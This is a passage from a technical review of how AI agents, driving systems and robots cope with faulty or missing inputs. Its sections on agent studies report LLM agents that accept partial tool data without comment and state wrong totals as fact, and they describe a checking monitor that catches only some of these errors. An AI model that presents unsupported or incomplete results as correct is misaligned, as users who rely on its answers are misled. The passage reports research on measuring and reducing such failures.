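Scores for the three explicit errors were within a point of each other, though the errors call for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content a tool returns. Some wrong values, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, contradicted something the agent could check, but others may not have, in which case even a perfect agent would have missed them.

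The last row matters as much as the others. If one in every hundred apparently successful results were wrong, then at these rates only about 2% of the results that an agent treated as a problem would be wrong, so a supervisor could not rely on its complaints. However, some of the 26.8% may be reasonable reactions to correct but unwelcome results. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with a human coder on 85.9% of the trials that both assessed.

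Kraishan compared three *reasoning models*, which deliberate at length before they act, with instruction-tuned versions from the same families, which lack this step. Over 450 matched pairs of trials with a fault, the reasoning models noticed the problem 9.3 percentage points less often. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but recovered no more often.

The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. It was 6.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, though this result depended on the statistical method. It was 4.0 points for DeepSeek, which could have been chance. Three pairs are weak evidence about reasoning models in general. An agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it was counted as not noticing, which might put reasoning models at a disadvantage if they resolve such doubts while reasoning.

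In a further test, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was as expected. The instruction did not help, as the models noticed 60.6% of plausible wrong values without it and 59.6% with it. Kraishan contrasts this with earlier work in which a short warning did help models spot silent errors. Those models judged one result at a time, whereas an agent in the middle of a task also has a plan to follow.

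### Silent ingestion

An agent that misses a fault may give a wrong answer with full confidence. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave four agents 30 tasks with known answers, using real files and databases and a local web server, and introduced nine types of fault. They graded the final answers from 2,100 runs as correct, honest failures (the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no result) or *fabrications* (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact).

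When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication. When the system denied permission to read the data, 15.3% ended in a fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. In one partial-data run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word here, since the agent correctly added the rows it received, but its total would mislead anyone who relied on it as much as an invented figure would.

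Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them. When the data were partial or garbled, agents almost never repeated the call. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. These results did not fit another explanation the researchers had considered, in which an agent retries a broken tool until it runs short of steps and then invents something.

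In a more controlled test, the researchers kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit denial. This is good evidence that the returned content causes much of the difference in fabrication rates.

The type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model explained about 4%. Most of the variation came from elsewhere, perhaps from the tasks themselves.

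Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks an agent's answer against its tools' outputs before accepting it. Ordinary code checks whether the answer's main values appear in those outputs and, where the task asks for a total or an average, recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. A second language model checks for other problems, such as an answer to a different question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer.

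Across all faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version, which asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected almost as many correct answers (39) as wrong ones (46) in its 118 vetoes.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The code-only version did not reduce them. A total calculated from half the rows agrees with those rows, so comparing the answer with the tool's output cannot show that the output was incomplete. Detecting the missing rows requires information from outside the output, such as a separate count of the rows in the database.

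An instruction never to invent values lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not reduce fabrications after partial data. When an agent has not detected that data is missing, it treats its output as already following the instruction.

Written reasoning did reduce fabrications, which rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the researchers made the agents act without writing out their reasoning first. This does not necessarily contradict Kraishan's result. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning and graded their final answers, while Kraishan compared separately trained models and looked at whether they mentioned a fault. Some written thought before each action may help an agent catch bad data even if training it to deliberate for longer does not.

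Both studies tested fairly small or older models, so the percentages may be too pessimistic for the leading models of late 2026. Kraishan tested versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Kaynar and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, only to grade the answers.

A more capable model is not necessarily better at noticing degraded inputs. In the runs with faults, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% vs. 67.6%) but fabricated more often (19.0% vs. 5.5%). Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of the runs with partial data.

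### Glare, fog and dust: the Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to supervise it and take over when necessary. If glare or fog blinds its cameras, FSD has to notice and warn the driver early enough for them to react. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether it does.

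NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an investigation on 17 October into a suspected failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. It listed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles at that point.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Sriram and Shepardson describe in a Reuters report as a required step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency now suspects a more specific problem, that FSD's "degradation detection system" fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

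NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA says these observations raise "concerns". Its documents up to August 2026 contain no finding that the system is defective, and it still called the problem an "alleged defect" in a July letter to Tesla.

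Tesla introduced the detection system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. Without radar, FSD can no longer check the cameras against a different kind of sensor, so it has to detect fog or glare largely from images that the fog or glare has degraded. The investigation may determine whether this contributed to the crashes.

In June 2024, a day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to the detector. Tesla's analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA notes Tesla's public statement in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of reading the camera sensors, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. When the agency upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the detector update or which cars had it.

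Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles are not enough to calculate how often the detector fails. That would also require the number of times FSD encountered fog or glare and either handled it safely or warned the driver in time. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more incidents that may be related.

Some of the missing figures may come from NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July. NHTSA asks for the detector's thresholds and its counts of true alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once it appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

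NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the detector missed more real problems as a result. Another question is why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver may overlook a quieter warning even if the detector works perfectly, though a warning that sounds too often is also easy to ignore.

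Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on the individual crashes and false detections. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October and lists no step in the visibility case after the March upgrade.

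## Continuing to operate on partial or imperfect inputs

A system that detects fog on its cameras or missing blood results needs a way to keep operating until the input improves. It can use other inputs, estimate the missing one, rely on earlier information, switch to a simpler way of working or get help from a person. Most practical systems combine several of these methods because each fails under different conditions.

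### Redundant sensors and shared causes

The simplest protection is a second sensor that measures the same thing. The system receives both readings and continues with one when the other fails. If each sensor is out 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both are out 0.01% of the time.

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes, such as a common power supply or software update, by assuming that a fraction *β* of each sensor's failures has a cause that disables both. If *q* is the chance that one sensor fails, then

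*P*(both fail) ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

If two sensors each fail 1% of the time, and 10% of those failures have a cause that disables both, then both fail together about 0.11% of the time. That is about eleven times as often as if their failures were independent. An extra sensor, even of a different type, helps little if the same cause disables it too. For example, a camera and a radar on the same power cable both fail when the cable breaks.

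Tests of sensor faults can miss correlated failures. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) introduces a benchmark with ten types of sensor failure but disturbs only one sensor at a time, leaving correlated failures to future work. A good score on it does not show that a model would keep working if several sensors shared a fault.

### Weighting each source by its reliability

When two sensors both work but one is less accurate, the system can combine their readings, which engineers call *fusion*. The inverse-variance rule gives each reading a weight that shrinks as its error grows:

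*x̂* = (*x*₁/*σ*₁² + *x*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the readings and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of their errors. If the errors are independent and average zero, this estimate has the smallest variance of any weighted average of the two readings, 1/(1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²).

Suppose a radar measures the distance to the car ahead as 40 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and a camera measures it as 45 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m. The radar gets 80% of the weight and the camera 20%, so the combined estimate is 41 m. Its standard deviation is 0.9 m, slightly lower than the radar's.

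Now suppose fog raises the camera's standard deviation to 6 m. If the system still gives the camera a fifth of the weight, the standard deviation of the combined estimate rises to 1.4 m, which is worse than ignoring the camera. If the system updates the weights, the camera's share drops below 3% and the combined standard deviation stays just under 1 m. The rule therefore depends on current estimates of each sensor's error, which must come from some method of detecting degradation.

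Sensor fusion also helps less when the sensors' errors share a cause. If two equally accurate sensors have errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging them reduces the variance from *σ*² to *σ*²(1 + *ρ*)/2. This halves the variance if the errors are independent, but removes only 5% of it if the correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, a system that wrongly assumes independence will report a variance of *σ*²/2, about half the true value.

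Learned models can apply the same idea to the features they extract from each sensor. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a corrupted sensor with a working one can give worse results than using the working one alone. Its method estimates how uncertain the camera's features are and gives the unreliable ones less weight. On a task of labelling every part of a 3D scene, sensor failures lowered this method's score by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an earlier system.

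Giving a whole sensor a single weight is often too crude. When mud covers the left half of a lens, reducing the camera's weight also discounts the clean right half. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) criticises earlier driving systems for this and proposes suppressing only the damaged regions. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses camera, lidar or both combined for each object, using an estimate of how reliable the sensors are across the whole scene.

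### Training with inputs randomly removed

A model that always received both camera and lidar data in training may do badly when either is missing. Developers can prepare it by blanking one input at random in some training examples, so that it has to learn to answer from the other. The model then needs no separate signal that an input is missing, provided the missing input looks the same in use as it did in training.

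*MambaFusion* (2026) applies this method, with a dropout probability of 15%, to an object detector for driving. The detector kept 87.9% of its overall detection score without cameras and 79.7% without lidar. Its mean average precision, a narrower measure of how well it finds objects, fell further without lidar, to 67.3% of normal. The paper concludes that the detector preserves essential safety margins, but these averages cannot establish that because they do not show whether the missed objects were distant parked cars or nearby pedestrians.

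The best design also depends on which sensor is likely to fail. Of the methods compared in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), the paper's own was the most precise with lidar alone, scoring 0.64, down from 0.67 with lidar and cameras together. Another method, UniBEV, was the most precise with cameras alone, but scored only 0.35.

Random removal also prepares a model only for inputs that are visibly absent, not for a frozen picture, which did more harm than a black one in most of the robot tests described earlier. Developers can add frozen pictures to the training, but they have to anticipate each such fault.

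### Filling in missing values

*Imputation* replaces a missing value with an estimate, so a model that needs a complete set of readings can still run. The estimate may be an average from the training data, the last value received or a prediction from the other readings. The danger is that the model treats the estimate as a measurement.

In the earlier blood-test example, 5% of the patients were getting worse and most results were normal. If a patient's sample is late, software that fills each gap with the most common result enters "normal" and lowers the patient's estimated risk from 5% to about 1%, even though no result has arrived.

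*Multiple imputation* avoids this by trying several plausible values and combining the answers. On this ward, 13.5% of results would be abnormal, giving a risk of about 30%, and 86.5% would be normal, giving a risk of about 1%. The weighted average is 5%, the same as before the test.

Even this estimate is wrong if the value is missing for a reason related to the patient's health. When nurses postpone a blood sample because they are busy resuscitating someone, the missing result is a warning sign. A model can learn to use such signs if its developers mark which values are missing. But the marker will mislead it when results go missing for a new reason, such as a computer failure in the laboratory.

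Similar methods for cameras and lidar usually estimate the model's internal features instead of raw images. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) repairs the features of a sensor that still sends a corrupted signal, but does not try to reconstruct those of a sensor that has failed completely. The paper contrasts this with ModalPatch, which predicts temporarily missing features from recent ones. That approach suits a camera that drops out briefly, but the earlier features match the scene less well as the gap gets longer.

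### Acting on a belief about what is hidden

A system can also keep operating by predicting how the world has changed since its last good observation. This uses only the prediction step of the belief calculation described earlier, so uncertainty usually grows until a new observation arrives.

Suppose a car loses sight of the vehicle ahead. At that moment it knows the vehicle's position with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and its speed with one of 1 m/s. If the errors are independent and the vehicle holds its speed, the standard deviation of its position after *t* seconds, in metres, is

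√(0.5² + *t*²)

This comes to 1.1 m after one second and 5 m after five. The car can keep driving safely for a while by leaving a larger gap as the uncertainty grows. The method fails when the prediction assumes something false, for example if the vehicle ahead brakes unexpectedly.

A system should choose its action based on how likely each possible state is, not only on the most likely state. If a parked van hides the pavement, there may be a 2% chance that someone is about to step out in front of the car. A car that acted only on the most likely state, an empty pavement, would not slow down. If the owner rates a collision as a harm of 10,000 and a short delay as a harm of 5, driving on has an expected harm of 200, so the car should slow down.

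### Simpler fallbacks and requests for help

A *fallback* performs somewhat worse than the main method but needs less from the input. When blood results stop arriving, the triage assistant can use a score based on vital signs alone. In a robot, a simple controller that engineers can verify may take over from a learned one when a monitor detects unsafe conditions.

A system that falls back to a simpler mode when its inputs degrade has to switch while that mode can still work safely. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, plus another 10 m if the switch takes half a second. If fog has already cut its view to 40 m, braking at that rate won't stop the car before it reaches an obstacle that appears at the edge of its view. A fallback also fails if it depends on the same faulty input as the normal mode. Because it rarely runs, its faults can go unnoticed for a long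 time.

A system can also *abstain*, giving no answer when its confidence is too low, and pass the case to a person. If its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, the answers it still gives will contain fewer errors. But each referral takes up the person's time. Suppose the triage assistant handles 20 patients an hour and refers 10% of them to a senior nurse, who spends six minutes on each, or 12 minutes an hour in total. If the laboratory's computers fail and the share rises to 60%, the nurse has 72 minutes of work in every hour, so the ward cannot refer every doubtful patient, even though that is still the cautious choice.

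### Agents whose tools fail

An agent with a faulty tool can retry it, use a different tool, answer from the model's own knowledge or report that it cannot finish. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle such faults. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside software.

To make the faults realistic, the researchers collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and used GPT-4o to classify the reported failures. A program placed between the agents and their tools then introduced faults in similar proportions. Of these faults, 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed values, and 10% were delays or missing replies.

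Two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, attempted 25 tasks in each of three agent frameworks. Each combination ran three times with faults, three times with the program in place but inactive, and three times without it, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model graded the results.

Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. An operator who monitored only whether runs finished would have noticed little. Unfinished runs were scored as zero, but they explain only a small part of the drop, since scores fell by 57% even among runs that finished both with and without faults.

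With faults, the larger and smaller models retained almost exactly the same estimated share of their normal scores, though the uncertainty was wide enough that either could have a modest advantage. The larger model finished fewer runs with faults present (91.1% vs. 95.6%), but about half of that gap existed without faults. Its finished answers scored slightly higher (3.68 vs. 3.26).

Scores fell by 97% on a task about trends in games, which needed live data, but by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do without a tool. In one run, the larger model did all the conversions from memory, and the grader gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Answering from memory is a reasonable fallback for converting miles to kilometres, but it would produce an invented answer to a question about live data.

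Of the three frameworks, LangChain lost the least. The framework supplied with the benchmark lost more, perhaps because its runs averaged 8.6 faults, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. OpenAI's framework also lost more than LangChain, though its runs averaged only 1.8 faults. The number of faults therefore cannot explain that difference, which could be due to chance. Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence on frameworks suggestive.

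The results come from two open-weight models of one family, so they may not hold for other models. Permanent faults made up 91% of the mix, partly because people are more likely to report faults that persist. Of the 1,905 faults that occurred, only 9 were brief or intermittent, so retrying had almost no chance to help. The scores also do not separate avoidable losses from unavoidable ones. If the only source of a figure is permanently down, the best an agent can do is say so, and it may still get a low score.

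### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city were already programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. When a car's software has low confidence in whether it may proceed, it requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Tandon and colleagues explain that remote assistants advise the car but do not drive it.

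According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that the first signals went out around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Around 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot. Service resumed in most areas the next day.

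The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's managers told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 they had not stopped earlier because they wanted passengers to finish their journeys and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone retrieved it after the rest. A summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, not vehicles.

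These figures do not show how many cars blocked a street. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, and some retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) contain 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency believes many more went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency.

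A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move another that was in their way, and a third blocked a crew on its way to a different fire. Seven of the 42 reports concerned cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline was supposed to help when a car could not clear the road by itself, but it was overloaded at the same time as the remote assistants. Police officers and firefighters then became the last fallback, while calls to the fire department were 58% above average.

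The first explanations focused on the mobile network. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* also describes a loss of communication. Waymo instead attributes the delays to the number of requests. Both may have contributed, but most of the stopped cars probably still had a connection, since nearly all eventually drove on.

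### Why the fallback failed for the fleet

Waiting for confirmation is cautious and usually causes little delay for a single car. Waymo adopted the procedure during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. It caused problems when hundreds of cars needed confirmation from the same small group of people.

Suppose *N* cars each drive for an average of *T* minutes between requests, and the assistants can answer *μ* requests a minute. The average wait *W* cannot be shorter than

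*W* ≥ *N*/*μ* − *T*

In an invented example, 800 cars share assistants who can answer 40 requests a minute. Normally each car asks once an hour, and the assistants have plenty of spare time. In a blackout, the cars follow their usual rules for asking for help, but each now asks after every five minutes of driving. The average wait is then at least 800/40 − 5 = 15 minutes, so at least three quarters of the fleet is standing still.

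Like redundant sensors, remote assistance fails when problems share a cause. A small team can serve a large fleet if the cars run into difficulty independently, because their requests are spread over the day. In a blackout, every car in the area may need help at once. As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026).

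The situation may have been worse than the formula suggests, because a waiting car can block others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. Smith also suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that identifies which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need an operator's attention. This could help the team clear the ambulance's route first, but it would not increase the number of requests they can answer.

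Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in remote assistance requests about dark traffic signals, and can also mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told a hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Reducing requests can work better than adding staff. In the invented example, doubling the number of assistants still leaves at least half the cars waiting, whereas the original team could keep up if each car requested help only once every 30 minutes. But Waymo's change also removes a human check when junctions are most chaotic, so it is safe only if the cars judge dark signals well on their own. The cars also have to receive the message about the blackout. If an outage also took down the mobile network, a car could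 lose both the message and contact with the assistants.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). San Francisco has asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to let local agencies test those plans in exercises. This would address the main weakness, which a test with one car at one junction without working traffic lights would not have revealed.

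### Pausing before the flood

Floods can also strand many cars at once. Standing water hides the road surface, so a car's cameras may not show how deep the water is. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after some had driven onto flooded roads in Texas, and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta even after a software update.

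On 18 November 2026, a storm brought San Francisco its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, and it paused the service shortly after 11 a.m. At least five cars still got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger said staff needed half an hour to remotely move her car into the right-hand lane. Waymo resumed the service the next day.

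Waymo paused service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before more storms and unusually high tides arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company gave no date for resuming and planned to bring cars back gradually as conditions improved.

A pause ordered in advance is a fallback for the whole fleet. It takes the cars off the road while they can still drive themselves to a depot, so they do not all need assistants or tow trucks at once. Five cars got stuck in the first flood, while the blackout required at least 63 retrievals, but the two events are too different to tell how much the smaller fleet and earlier pause helped.

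Pausing early means losing the entire service. That loss was modest in November, when the mayor was urging people to avoid unnecessary travel, but it would be much greater in a city that relied on robotaxis to evacuate people without cars. An early pause also requires a forecast. Meteorologists could warn of the storms in advance, but nobody predicted the substation fire, and an earthquake would strike with hundreds of cars already on the road carrying passengers.

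## Adapting to changed conditions and recovering

Waymo could pause its service for a storm because the storm was temporary. A system cannot wait out a lasting change, such as a laboratory no longer offering a blood test or a robot losing part of a leg.

Bennis calls a return to the earlier state *elasticity* and a restructuring to suit new conditions *plasticity*. The hospital's triage assistant has only elasticity so far. When blood results stop arriving, it drops to its reduced state and waits until they have arrived normally for 30 minutes. If the laboratory has closed for good, that never happens. The hospital estimates that losing the two functions dropped in the reduced state causes 4.5 points of harm an hour. After nine hours, that adds up to as much harm as an hour without the danger flags.

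A system that adapts can change its model's parameters, its estimate of the conditions it is working in, or its plan for the task.

### Updating a model on unlabelled inputs

*Test-time adaptation* updates a model's parameters while the model is in use. Nobody supplies the correct answers for the new inputs, so the method needs something else to learn from. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the model's own confidence. Their method minimises the *entropy* of the predictions:

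*H*(*ŷ*) = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*ŷ*<sub>*c*</sub>) log *p*(*ŷ*<sub>*c*</sub>)

where *p*(*ŷ*<sub>*c*</sub>) is the probability that the model gives to class *c*. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and zero when one class gets all of it. With natural logarithms, a 60–40 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and a 90–10 split has one of 0.33. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often right and that heavier corruption raised entropy, so they used lower entropy as a stand-in for lower error.

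Tent handles one batch of inputs at a time. It first recalculates the average and spread of the signals inside the network, which fog or noise may have shifted, and uses them to return the signals to a standard scale. After the model makes its predictions, Tent computes their entropy, calculates how that entropy depends on certain scale and shift settings in the network, and adjusts those settings slightly to lower it. The new settings take effect from the next batch. These settings make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and Tent leaves the rest unchanged.

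On ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating the averages and spreads alone. But when a model trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent learns from the model's own predictions, and most of its predictions on the house numbers were already wrong.

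### Collapse and resetting

The ImageNet-C test was also fairly easy, because the model restarted from its original parameters for each type of corruption. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested models under continually changing conditions. Each test run has 7.5 million images, and one corruption gradually fades as another sets in. At the easiest of three difficulty levels, a model classified 34.1% of images correctly without adapting and 3.9% with Tent. At the middle level, six of the eight existing methods they tested did worse than no adaptation.

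The cause is a feedback loop in which each update strengthens the model's confident predictions, including the wrong ones, and so makes similar errors more likely in the next batch. Eventually the model assigns nearly every picture to a few classes, a failure known as *model collapse*. Tent's objective cannot prevent this, because a model that labels every picture "dog" with full confidence has an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

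Press and colleagues proposed a deliberately crude remedy that restores the original parameters after every 1,000 updates. This raised accuracy at the easiest level to 49.3% and beat all the earlier methods. However, each reset also discards anything useful the model has learned, even when the model's performance has not deteriorated.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model only when it shows signs of collapse. For each batch they average the model's raw scores, turn the averages into probabilities *p̂*<sub>*c*</sub>, and compute

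*C*<sub>*t*</sub> = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p̂*<sub>*c*</sub> log *p̂*<sub>*c*</sub>

The method tracks a number that rises towards zero as the predictions concentrate in fewer classes. When this number exceeds its running average, the method resets part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin. It resets more layers when the excess is larger. An additional term in the objective pulls parameters that mattered for earlier conditions back towards their earlier values.

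At the hardest level of the test by Press and colleagues, ROID, a strong existing method, reached 12.5% accuracy. Periodic full resets raised this to 15.4%, and selective resets to 22.2%. Selective resets gave a large relative gain, but the model still misclassified nearly four images in five.

Another experiment shows how much learning a full reset can erase. Lim and colleagues repeated the same four corruptions 20 times, so that a model could benefit from earlier exposure to them.

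| Method | Accuracy on first round | Accuracy on twentieth round |
|---|---|---|
| ROID without resets | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| With periodic full resets | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| With selective resets | 35.7% | 43.0% |

With full resets, the model had to adapt to each corruption almost as if it had never encountered it before. A system used where fog is common would lose much of its earlier adaptation to fog with each reset.

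### Inferring hidden conditions from recent experience

A walking robot that steps from concrete onto mud has to adjust within a fraction of a second or fall, which leaves no time to learn from thousands of images. *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), describes a robot that adjusts this quickly without changing any of its parameters during use.

Training happens in simulation, in two phases. In the first, the simulator provides 17 numbers describing conditions that a real robot could not observe directly, such as friction, the weight of its load and the strength of its motors. A network compresses these into eight numbers, written *z*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the walking policy learns to choose movements based on *z*<sub>*t*</sub>, the robot's current state and its previous action.

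In the second phase, an adaptation module learns to estimate *z*<sub>*t*</sub> without seeing the conditions. It receives only the robot's last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

*ẑ*<sub>*t*</sub> = *φ*(*x*<sub>*t*−50:*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−50:*t*−1</sub>)

This can work because the same command moves a leg differently on ice and on gravel, so the gap between the intended and actual movement helps reveal what the ground is like. During training, the researchers let the robot walk using the module's poor early estimates. Otherwise the module would have been trained only on smooth walking and would not have learned what to do after a stumble.

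On the real robot, which weighs about 12 kg, the module updated its estimate ten times a second and the walking policy acted a hundred times a second. The robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail and 80% on rubble and pebbles. It had not been trained on stairs or sinking ground. An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data to adapt to a new situation, and a robot that cannot yet walk there may damage itself while collecting that data.

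The module can still represent only differences that affected walking during its training, and damage to the robot's body may be well outside that range. Later work widens the training to cover such damage. *LocoFormer* (2025) trains a single policy on many body shapes and gives it a memory that spans several attempts. Under this policy, a four-legged robot reduced to three legs tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking after two to three seconds. After the researchers cut off the robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it learned to move forward with larger thigh swings.

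Heavier robots have less room to compensate with quick steps. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) let the policy set its own stepping rhythm when a motor loses power. They tested it on a 68 kg robot, but only on flat ground outside simulation. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers failures as severe as the loss of both hind legs, after which the robot can no longer walk but keeps the essential capability of moving from place to place by dragging its body.

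A robot that has lost part of a leg can also try out several gaits, but each trial affects the next. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026), each short trial starts from whatever position the last one ended in. The method looks for a gait that should keep working over a longer walk, since one that does well briefly may not last.

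### Changing plan within a task

When a tool fails, a language-model agent can retry, switch tools or stop. The right choice depends on whether the fault will clear and whether another tool can do the job. Tests with random faults are a poor measure of how well an agent chooses, because an agent that retries without assessing the fault will look skilful whenever the fault clears.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removes this element of luck by fixing in advance what each task requires. In one scenario, the original tool remains usable and retrying can succeed. In another, the researchers block that tool for the whole task, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the third, they block every workable path, and the agent should stop and pass the problem on. The tools that remain open also have temporary faults. By default, each call has a 40% chance of a fault,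 with at most five faults per task. Some produce an error message, while others silently return partial, outdated or wrong data.

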